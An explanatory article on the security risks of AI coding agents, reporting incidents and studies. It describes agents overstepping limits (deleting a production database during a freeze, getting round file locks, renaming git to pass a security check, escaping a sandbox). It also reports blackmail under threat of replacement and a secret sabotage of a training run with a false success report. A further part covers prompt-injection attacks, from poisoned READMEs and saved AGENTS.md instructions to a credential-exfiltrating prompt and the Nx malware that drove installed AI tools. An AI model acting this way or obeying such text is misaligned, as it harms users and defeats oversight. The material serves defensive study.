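In 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese summary of Docker's article, says he had told the agent 11 times in capital letters to make no changes. On the ninth day, during a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the production database, including more than 1,200 records of executives. It had concluded that recreating a table was the best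 way to fix a fault in the database's structure. Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the production one, so that protecting production data didn't depend on the agent following instructions.

Docker explains the failure by saying that the model receives both the ban and the observation that deletion is the cleanest fix, and that the two carry equal weight. That overstates it, because developers train models to prioritize instructions over incidental text. But this training only makes such failures less likely. Anthropic likewise says that measures applied to the model affect what an agent tends to do without limiting what it can do. Text planted by an attacker also reaches the model by the same route.

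How well a ban works also depends on the model. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one partway through. Another model then continued the session by writing the user's messages and the computer's responses. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but found it was read-only. It could report the problem or get round the lock, for example by changing the file's permissions. They then put an explicit ban in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro entirely stopped bypassing the lock, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued to bypass it.

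Most overreach in these trials was mild. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale where 1 is the least concerning, and they used a colleague's credentials in only 1% to 6% of the sessions where they could.

Many company rules never reach the agent. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer points out that agents haven't had the training employees get and don't retain rules between sessions. A standing instruction file partly solves this, because the agent program loads it each session. But the file contains only the rules someone has thought to write down, and in NordLayer's first case the written instructions led the assistant to the passwords.

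### Why greater capability cuts both ways

In Anthropic's experience, weaker models tend to fail through simple mistakes, such as misunderstanding their situation. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes but find unforeseen routes to a goal, including ways past limits that no one had spelled out. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a similar pattern in an internally deployed model, which kept looking for ways past restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

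The locked file shows why both effects can occur together. A weak model might edit the wrong file, or give up when the computer refuses the change. A stronger one finds the right file, understands why the edit failed and knows several ways to remove the obstacle. Those skills are useful when the file is locked by accident, but the model can also use them to get past a deliberate lock. Lim and Neo cite a case that Anthropic found by monitoring its own internal use, in which a security check blocked git, the standard tool for managing code. Claude Mythos 5 gave the tool a different name to get past the check.

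Losses can grow even as agents make fewer errors, because expected loss is roughly the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. If an agent fails half as often but its employer gives it enough extra access to do five times the damage, the expected loss is two and a half times as large. Anthropic says that safeguards and training have steadily lowered the chance of failure while the possible damage keeps growing. By the company's own count, its automated review catches about 83% of overreaching actions before they run and misses roughly one in six.

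### When the model acts against the organisation

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats* tested 16 models as agents in fictional workplaces where harmful behaviour was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. In one scenario, the model could threaten to reveal an affair involving a person connected with its replacement. In another, it could send confidential files to a competitor. The programmer Simon Willison reported that models from every developer behaved harmfully in at least some cases.

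*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports later measurements for Anthropic models of that period. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. One experimental baseline reached 65% on blackmail alone. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

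The researchers think gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training was ordinary chat without tools. Given an agent's job and a dramatic situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Training on examples of models simply refusing reduced Sonnet 4's rate only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%.

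Those rates are now out of date. The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's claim that its models have stopped blackmailing in tests since Claude Haiku 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios, and every model it tested refused the espionage. It recommends harder and less public scenarios, which is sensible because good behaviour on a well-known test is now weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

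Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new ones. In their sabotage scenario, the agent works for an AI laboratory and has objected to a training run on ethical grounds. The project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a crucial data file with zeros so that the training had no real effect, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model:

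| Model | Changed the work secretly | Intervened openly without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

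When an agent intervenes openly, the employer can deal with it much more easily because the team can reverse the change, but the agent is still overriding the people it works for.

Another scenario put the agent on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered or created records to help conceal the fraud in 13 of 20 runs. This is the older problem of a tool serving a dishonest user. In a separate run, it instead sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and, although he had told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on his figures. Many people would sympathise, but an agent could do the same to an innocent employee it had misjudged, and nobody could recall the message.

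The usual objection to all these experiments is that the scenarios are contrived. The 2025 study gave the model few options, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for failures and tailored details to particular models. They warn against using the results to rank models. Some models also produce output saying that the scenario may be a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether its behaviour differed when it mentioned a test.

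The objection is right about frequency, since 11 runs out of 20 don't show that an agent would secretly sabotage half of its employer's projects. But it is a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour, because the founder's laptop held only the sort of spreadsheets, minutes and emails that real ones do. Lynch and colleagues also cite one incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's proposed code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

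## How can an outsider use an employee's agent as an insider?

An outsider can use an employee's agent without stealing the employee's password. The outsider can plant instructions in something the agent will read, persuade the employee to run a prompt the outsider wrote, or get a malicious program onto the employee's computer and have it start the agent. In each case the agent acts under the employee's account, so its requests to the company's file servers and databases look like the employee's own.

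Here, "prompt injection" covers both planted text and borrowed prompts. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the test report released with the model), Anthropic uses the term only for planted text.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), including the user's request and the contents of every file the agent opens. The agent program adds markers to show where each part came from, but neither the markers nor the model's training stops a file's text from influencing the next tool call. The agent couldn't use the file if its text had no influence.

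Databases have a similar weakness. If a website is badly written, an attacker can type a database command into the box meant for a name, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by having the website send its own command separately from the name, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because the same computation interprets both the instructions and the data.

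Telling the agent to ignore all instructions in files wouldn't work, because a developer who asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project wants it to follow the steps in the README. The agent has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write harmful instructions that look just like legitimate ones.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) says that prompt injection cannot be prevented in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

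Inherited access then makes the agent a confused deputy, as in Goel's README example. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a similar attack through text hidden in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Checking the requester's rights before each action would stop an employee from misusing a company-wide agent, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the request comes from the developer's own agent and the developer has the right to see the data.

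### Hostile content that the agent reads

According to Anthropic, hostile content can be hidden text, a manipulated image or a deceptive button on a web page. It can also arrive through a connector that the company has vetted. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned README into the model's input.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network that used a repository with no malicious code for a reviewer to find. The README gives normal-looking setup steps for a software package that fails on first use. The error message includes a command presented as the fix, and the agent runs it, as many developers would. The command fetches harmful code from a source the attacker controls and executes it, which gives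 the attacker a live connection to the computer with the developer's privileges.

The AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire demonstration targeted agents that were reviewing code for security problems. The researchers added misleading documentation to a copy of geopy, a common Python library for looking up geographic coordinates. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that this documentation could get both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run a malicious program from the library without asking the user. Both agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands. The same text worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 and on GPT-5.5.

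Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, told ITPro that this points to "a structural property of how these agents work" rather than a bug. An unchanged attack that works on two companies' products is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, which varies greatly between models.

### How often injected instructions succeed

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5% to 6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker learned from earlier failures. The figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses.

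The second number is larger mainly because the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 100, the formula gives about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower because attempts aren't independent, and perhaps also because 0.1% is rounded. The lack of independence is clearer in an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, where the formula would predict 99%. Evidently some tasks fail quickly under attack, while others resist nearly every attack, so repeated attempts at them achieve little.

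Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum. The replacement, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts the rates were:

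| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and it favours Anthropic's models. The company tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rivals' public versions may have included some, so safeguards don't explain the lead. The choice of attacks might explain it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the reverse of the order in Anthropic's table. Customers also have few published results to compare. VentureBeat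 found that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering only connectors, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Many tasks can also be vulnerable even when few attempts succeed. In a separate coding test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, which it had already practised on against earlier models. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attack. Adding probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, cut the success rate to 0.18% and the number of scenarios breached to 4.

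No attack succeeded against Opus 5 running in auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on outgoing actions, in a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. This result attracted the most attention, and The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers. A perfect score against one collection of browser attacks evidently doesn't carry over to a poisoned code library. No attack in that test succeeded against Sonnet 5 with auto mode either, but Friendly Fire worked on Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode.

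Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favor the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt risks detection. This is reassuring for a company worried about targeted attacks, but less so for untargeted ones, because an attacker can use a single poisoned web page to try every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect about ten successes.

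### A hostile prompt that the employee runs

Probes that inspect tool results cannot catch an attack that arrives in the user's own message. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. The email looked like ordinary collaboration, and the colleague started Claude Code with the prompt. Most of the prompt read like routine setup work, but one step had Claude read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the exfiltration in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

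Anthropic explains that its defences within the model depend on what the user intends. If an agent asked to summarise a web page opens a credentials file, a classifier (a smaller model that sorts normal behaviour from suspicious) can detect that the action doesn't match the request. In the exercise, the user's message contained the instruction to open the file, so the action matched the request. Developers also have legitimate reasons to ask an agent to use cloud credentials. Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model work in this situation, such as blocking the transfer or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

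The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The exercise didn't test any contractors. The claim is plausible for a contractor in a hurry, but a careful one might have asked why a setup step sends cloud keys to a stranger.

The 24 successes show that this prompt worked reliably. If the repeats were independent, its true success rate was probably between 80% and 99.9%. The successes provide little evidence about other prompts, since Anthropic reports no comparison with a blunter request or one that Claude might have found more suspicious. The company doesn't name the Claude model involved, and it didn't run the prompt on other developers' models. Anthropic describes only the one employee who fell for the email, so the exercise doesn't measure how often employees fall for such emails.

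TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, meaning those delivered through the chat. This result isn't comparable to the much higher figure above, because an automated attacking model generated the attacks, and their success rate may differ from that of a polite request from an apparent colleague. It therefore shouldn't reassure an employer whose staff paste in prompts that other people send them.

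Anthropic's team then found a second way the prompt could spread. They posted it in the company's internal chat for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. The team added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Malware that calls an installed agent: the Nx attack

A malicious program already running on the computer can write the agent's prompt itself. This happened in August 2025 to users of Nx, a tool that JavaScript developers use to build software. According to the Nx team's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated pipeline on GitHub to steal the token that Nx used to publish on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On August 26 they published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours.

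Installing one of these versions automatically ran a script under the developer's account. Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the leaked data and notified victims. According to its analysis, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the script collected environment variables and login tokens for GitHub and npm directly. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with approval prompts switched off and asked them to list files likely to be sensitive. It then published what it had gathered in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Wiz thinks the attackers chose this method to avoid running a server that investigators could trace.

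The attackers exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users this way, including over 2,000 distinct credentials that investigators confirmed as genuine. An unknown number of other users ran the malware but had nothing published. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. In a later wave, they published over 500 repositories from one organisation. Nearly 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first repositories.

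The AI tools contributed little of this. About half the victims had one installed, and many of those tools failed because of expired credit, missing logins or other configuration problems. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attackers changed their prompt twice during the day, and the version that presented the search as an authorised security test was refused more often. Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. The AI step led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases, and many of those files were harmless parts of Nx itself. In Wiz's sample, more than 20,000 files contained fewer than 100 working secrets in total.

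*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes the attack as one of the first documented cases of its kind. The attackers' script already had the developer's access and could have searched the disk without an agent. Wiz suggests that using an agent makes the search more flexible and possibly harder for security software to recognise, but also gives it more ways to fail. In August 2025, the benefits do not seem to have justified the added risk of failure. Newer agents could search better, but they might also refuse more often, and the Nx figures don't show which effect would be larger.

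### Malicious add-ons and project settings

Employees can also install the attacker's material themselves, as an add-on that gives the agent new tools or instructions. An add-on can contain code, which runs on the computer, and text, which the model reads. Anthropic warns that the usual software checks, such as reviewing the source and pinning the version, cover the code but not the text. If an add-on is hosted on somebody else's server, its operator can also change it after the company has approved it.

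Even pinning a plugin to one reviewed version of its code can fail. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AIR Security disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Add-on marketplaces pin plugins this way, but the agents never verified that the code they received matched the reviewed version. An attacker could therefore run code on a developer's machine without the developer clicking anything.

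An outsider's code can sometimes run as soon as an employee opens a project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the simplest case, a repository included a settings file with a hook, a command that the agent program runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read the file while starting up and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The model wasn't involved, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

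### Instructions that survive the session

An injected instruction normally lasts as long as the conversation that contains it, but it can last much longer if the agent saves it. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned web page on Monday that contains a suggestion to record a "project convention" for future use. The agent writes it to its memory or to the project's file of standing instructions. When the employee starts a new session on Tuesday, the agent program loads the saved text before the employee types anything. That text is now among the instructions the agent is supposed to follow, with nothing to show that it came from a web page. Taking down the page doesn't remove the saved instruction, and if the employee shares the project file, colleagues' agents will load it too.

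An agent can also give text too much trust within a single session when it delegates work to another agent. Anthropic notes that a second agent can protect the main one by reading untrusted material and passing on only the facts. But if the main agent trusts the second agent's reports more than raw web text, it is more likely to follow an instruction that gets into a report than the same instruction on the original page.

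NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates the project-file version with Codex, which reads standing instructions from files named AGENTS.md. A malicious code library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md. The file's instructions made Codex add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of the summary it wrote for reviewers. The researchers had turned off the agent's internet access, but the attack still worked because the library was already in the project.

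OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk of using a compromised library. NVIDIA concedes that an attacker whose library is running can already execute code, which is enough to do plenty of damage without the agent. But the AGENTS.md file that the library writes also lets the attacker change the developer's program through an agent the developer trusts, with a misleading summary attached. NVIDIA recommends watching for unexpected changes to instruction files, and Anthropic expects that more products will need to scan saved material whenever a session starts. Removing the library after such an attack isn't enough, because the AGENTS.md file may still be in the project.

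## How does a sandbox limit what an agent can do?

A sandbox restricts the process that runs a command, so the limit applies whether the command came from a dishonest employee, a mistaken model or a poisoned README. In Goel's terms, a sandbox brings P, the agent's authority, closer to the minimum the task needs. How close depends on which resources the sandbox covers and how much the agent's code still shares with the rest of the computer.

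### Installing a package inside Claude Code's sandbox

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a charting library to a JavaScript project, and the model returns a tool call with an `npm install` command. Developers run this command all the time, but it is risky because npm downloads the library and all its dependencies, and any of those packages can contain a script that runs during installation, which is how the Nx malware ran.

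Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. This example assumes that the developer has turned it on and chosen the mode that runs most sandboxed commands without an approval prompt. On a Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a part of macOS that attaches a list of rules to a process. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with a restricted view of files and the network. In both cases, the limits are enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, and every program must go through it to open a file or a connection. The limits also cover any program that npm starts, including installation scripts.

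By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets a command read nearly the whole computer, so an installation script can open the file that holds the developer's AWS keys. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to protect. Someone has to block each one individually, or turn on a setting that blocks the home folder but keeps the project readable.

Writing is much more restricted. npm can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. To let it save downloads in a cache elsewhere in the home folder, the developer has to add that location to the settings. If an installation script tries to add a line to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, the kernel blocks the write, and on Linux the script gets an error such as "Read-only file system". The sandbox also blocks writes to certain files inside the project, including Claude Code's own settings and the list of connectors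 to start. Otherwise the script could add a hook to those settings, and Claude Code would later run it outside the sandbox.

A sandboxed script can start other programs, but they inherit its limits. On a Mac, the sandbox also blocks Apple Events, the messages that let one application control another, because a script could use them to make an unrestricted application do what the script itself can't.

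The command has no direct network access. It can connect only to a proxy, a go-between program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. When npm requests a connection to the package registry, the proxy checks the site's name against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty, so the developer normally sees a prompt and approves the registry. If an installation script then requests a connection to an unfamiliar server, the developer gets another prompt, and the proxy refuses the connection if they say no. If the script tries to connect without the proxy, the operating system blocks it, and on Linux the error is typically "Network is unreachable".

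When a sandboxed command fails, the error goes back to the model, which may propose running the command again outside the sandbox. This is often reasonable, because Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and neither do most database drivers, which don't use the proxy. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry without a prompt. Administrators can turn retries off and can make Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox isn't available. Otherwise, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, as it always does on Windows outside the Linux subsystem.

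An agent program could instead inspect each command and reject dangerous ones, but here it could check only the text `npm install`. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses), explains that an application can no longer monitor a command once the command starts other programs. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to call a forbidden one. The kernel, however, still handles every request from programs started this way.

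Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules, so blocking a credentials file in the sandbox doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Hooks and local connectors also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone for unattended work. It recommends isolating the whole Claude Code process with a container, a virtual machine or a separate Anthropic package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to everything.

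OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox for Codex that is on by default and, in its default settings, limits writing to the project and blocks network access. The sandbox also has a Windows version. Codex's defaults protect an employee who never opens the settings better than Claude Code's do.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Fewer prompts help because people pay less attention as prompts pile up, but the figure doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

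### What the agent's code shares with the laptop

With Seatbelt and bubblewrap, the agent's commands still run on the laptop's own kernel. If an installation script exploits a flaw in that kernel, it may be able to remove all of the sandbox's limits. Stronger boundaries put more software between the script and the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

A container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own files and its own view of running processes, but still uses the host's kernel. Google's gVisor adds a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the contained program's requests itself. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separated from the host by a program called a hypervisor. A malicious script inside one has to get past the hypervisor, or abuse a folder the user has shared, before it can reach the laptop.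 Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, run a stripped-down kernel so they start faster.

The startup times below come from *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng's (2026) paper on their own Linux sandbox. The paper reports benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are rough guides.

| Boundary | What the code shares with the laptop | What the user must trust | Speed and convenience |
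|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and any files the rules expose | The laptop's kernel and the rules | About 6 ms for Sandlock and 30 ms for bubblewrap; some tools fail |
| Container | The kernel and shared folders | The kernel and the container software | About 300 ms for Docker; someone has to maintain an image of the tools |
| gVisor | Shared folders and limited use of the kernel | gVisor's substitute kernel and the real one beneath it | About 200 ms; slower requests, and some build tools may fail |
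| Small virtual machine | Hardware and shared folders | The hypervisor and the file-sharing software | About 100 ms for Firecracker; file sharing and networking take effort |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware and shared folders | The hypervisor and the file-sharing software | A full system start, with more memory and disk space |
| Remote machine | Nothing, apart from files and credentials sent to it | The provider and its network controls | No local setup; no direct use of local files and programs |

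The container row describes containers on Linux. A Mac can't run Linux containers directly, so Docker runs them inside a Linux virtual machine, and they share the virtual machine's kernel.

A sandbox's settings matter as much as its type, so the table does not rank sandboxes from weakest to strongest. A virtual machine with the whole home folder mounted and an open network connection exposes more than a Seatbelt sandbox that allows one folder and one website. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers isolate less well than small virtual machines but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on the attack. Poor documentation makes such comparisons harder. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely explain their products thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them, but praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

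An agent on a remote machine can't reach the files on the developer's laptop, but the machine still needs the project's dependencies. Codex's cloud version installs them in a setup phase, which has network access and any secrets the developer has supplied. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. A malicious installation script could still steal the secrets during setup, but malicious instructions in a README couldn't later make the agent send them anywhere.

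### Sandlock's design and tests

Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock as open-source software. Sandlock relies on two Linux features that users can apply without administrator rights. Landlock lets a program give up access to files and network ports, for itself and everything it starts. Seccomp, a system-call filter, blocks chosen types of request to the kernel.

The kernel can enforce a rule such as "write only inside the project" by itself, because the rule is fixed before the command starts. A rule that allows connections only to the npm registry is harder to enforce, because the program supplies the address when it tries to connect. The kernel therefore pauses the program and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks it and connects using its own copy. If it only approved the request and let the program continue,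 another part of the program could change the address after the check.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a job. Installing packages needs the network, but running the project's tests afterwards may not, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Sandlock can hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them. A developer could use this to review an installation's changes before they reach the real project.

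Wang and Zheng checked the limits with ten small tests. In most, they tried one action the rules allowed and a similar one the rules forbade, such as connecting to a listed and an unlisted server. They also tried to exceed limits on memory and the number of processes. All ten tests gave the right result. This shows that the basic rules work, but nobody was trying to break them, and the paper doesn't cover flaws in the kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many different customers.

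In 20 runs of a trivial command on a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 ms, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 a minute, starting a new container at 300 ms each time would take nine seconds of every minute, compared with about a fifth of a second for Sandlock. The difference hardly matters if a developer keeps one container running for the whole session, because the container then starts only once.

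A second benchmark used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Sandlock handled about 75,200 write requests a second, compared with 75,500 with no sandbox, while Docker ran at about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. These runs used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which rarely involve the supervisor. With a rule that names a particular host, the supervisor must handle each message sent, and a short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay is negligible next to the seconds an agent waits for a model's reply. Installing packages and compiling code involve huge numbers of small file operations, and the paper doesn't measure how much the supervisor slows those when it captures file changes. That would have been a more useful test than Redis for a tool meant for coding agents.

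### SideKernel and the inconvenience of a virtual machine

SideKernel is a small virtual machine for running Claude Code on a Mac. Dimitrios Prasakis built it as a student project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, after an informal survey about why people don't sandbox their agents.

Of Prasakis's 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents, and 26 of those (38%) currently ran them in an isolated environment. Prasakis expects the true share to be lower, since a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. But the survey may have missed some sandboxes, because 7 of the 35 people who said they had never used an isolated environment gave as a reason that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Counting them would raise the figure to 49%. The most common reason, chosen by 21 of the 35, was that they had never considered using one.

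Only four of the 33 current and former users said that the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. Eight had to recreate their tools and logins, eight struggled with networking, and seven found it hard to share files with the sandbox. If these answers are typical, an employer would persuade more staff to use a sandbox by providing a ready-made one than by finding one that starts a fraction of a second faster.

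SideKernel is designed to address those complaints. It mounts the current folder automatically, copies in the user's Claude Code add-ons and saves installed software between sessions. Prasakis compared it with four similar products on 23 tests, each checking whether the product has a built-in way to do a particular task, such as pasting an image into the agent's session. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. He didn't measure speed or attack any of the products.

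Prasakis designed the tests and scored his own product, which he acknowledges as a source of bias. A bigger problem for anyone choosing a sandbox is that every test counts equally. SideKernel can cut off the internet while leaving Claude's own service reachable, but its users can't allow a list of other sites. That failure counts as much as not being able to paste an image. Docker Sandboxes can restrict the network to chosen sites, so it is the better choice for a company worried about exfiltration, even though the two products' scores are tied.

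Some of SideKernel's convenience features also weaken the boundary. When a program inside the virtual machine opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes the port available on the Mac. This lets a developer view a test website without any setup, but a malicious program can offer its own service to the Mac in the same way. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

### Why Claude Cowork moved its agent out of the virtual machine

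Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, which is for people who mostly don't write code. The Linux machine can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that an earlier version of Cowork used four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image, which is a lot for an ordinary office laptop.

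The first version of Cowork ran everything inside the machine, including the agent loop, the part of the program that sends text to the model and acts on its tool calls. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this because no program outside the machine could exempt a command from its limits. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides which commands to sandbox, and a persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can get it to run a command without limits.

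But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. So Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors onto the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when Anthropic updated it, and some needed to reach programs on the host, such as a local database. Anthropic now treats a local connector like any other software an employee might install, and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

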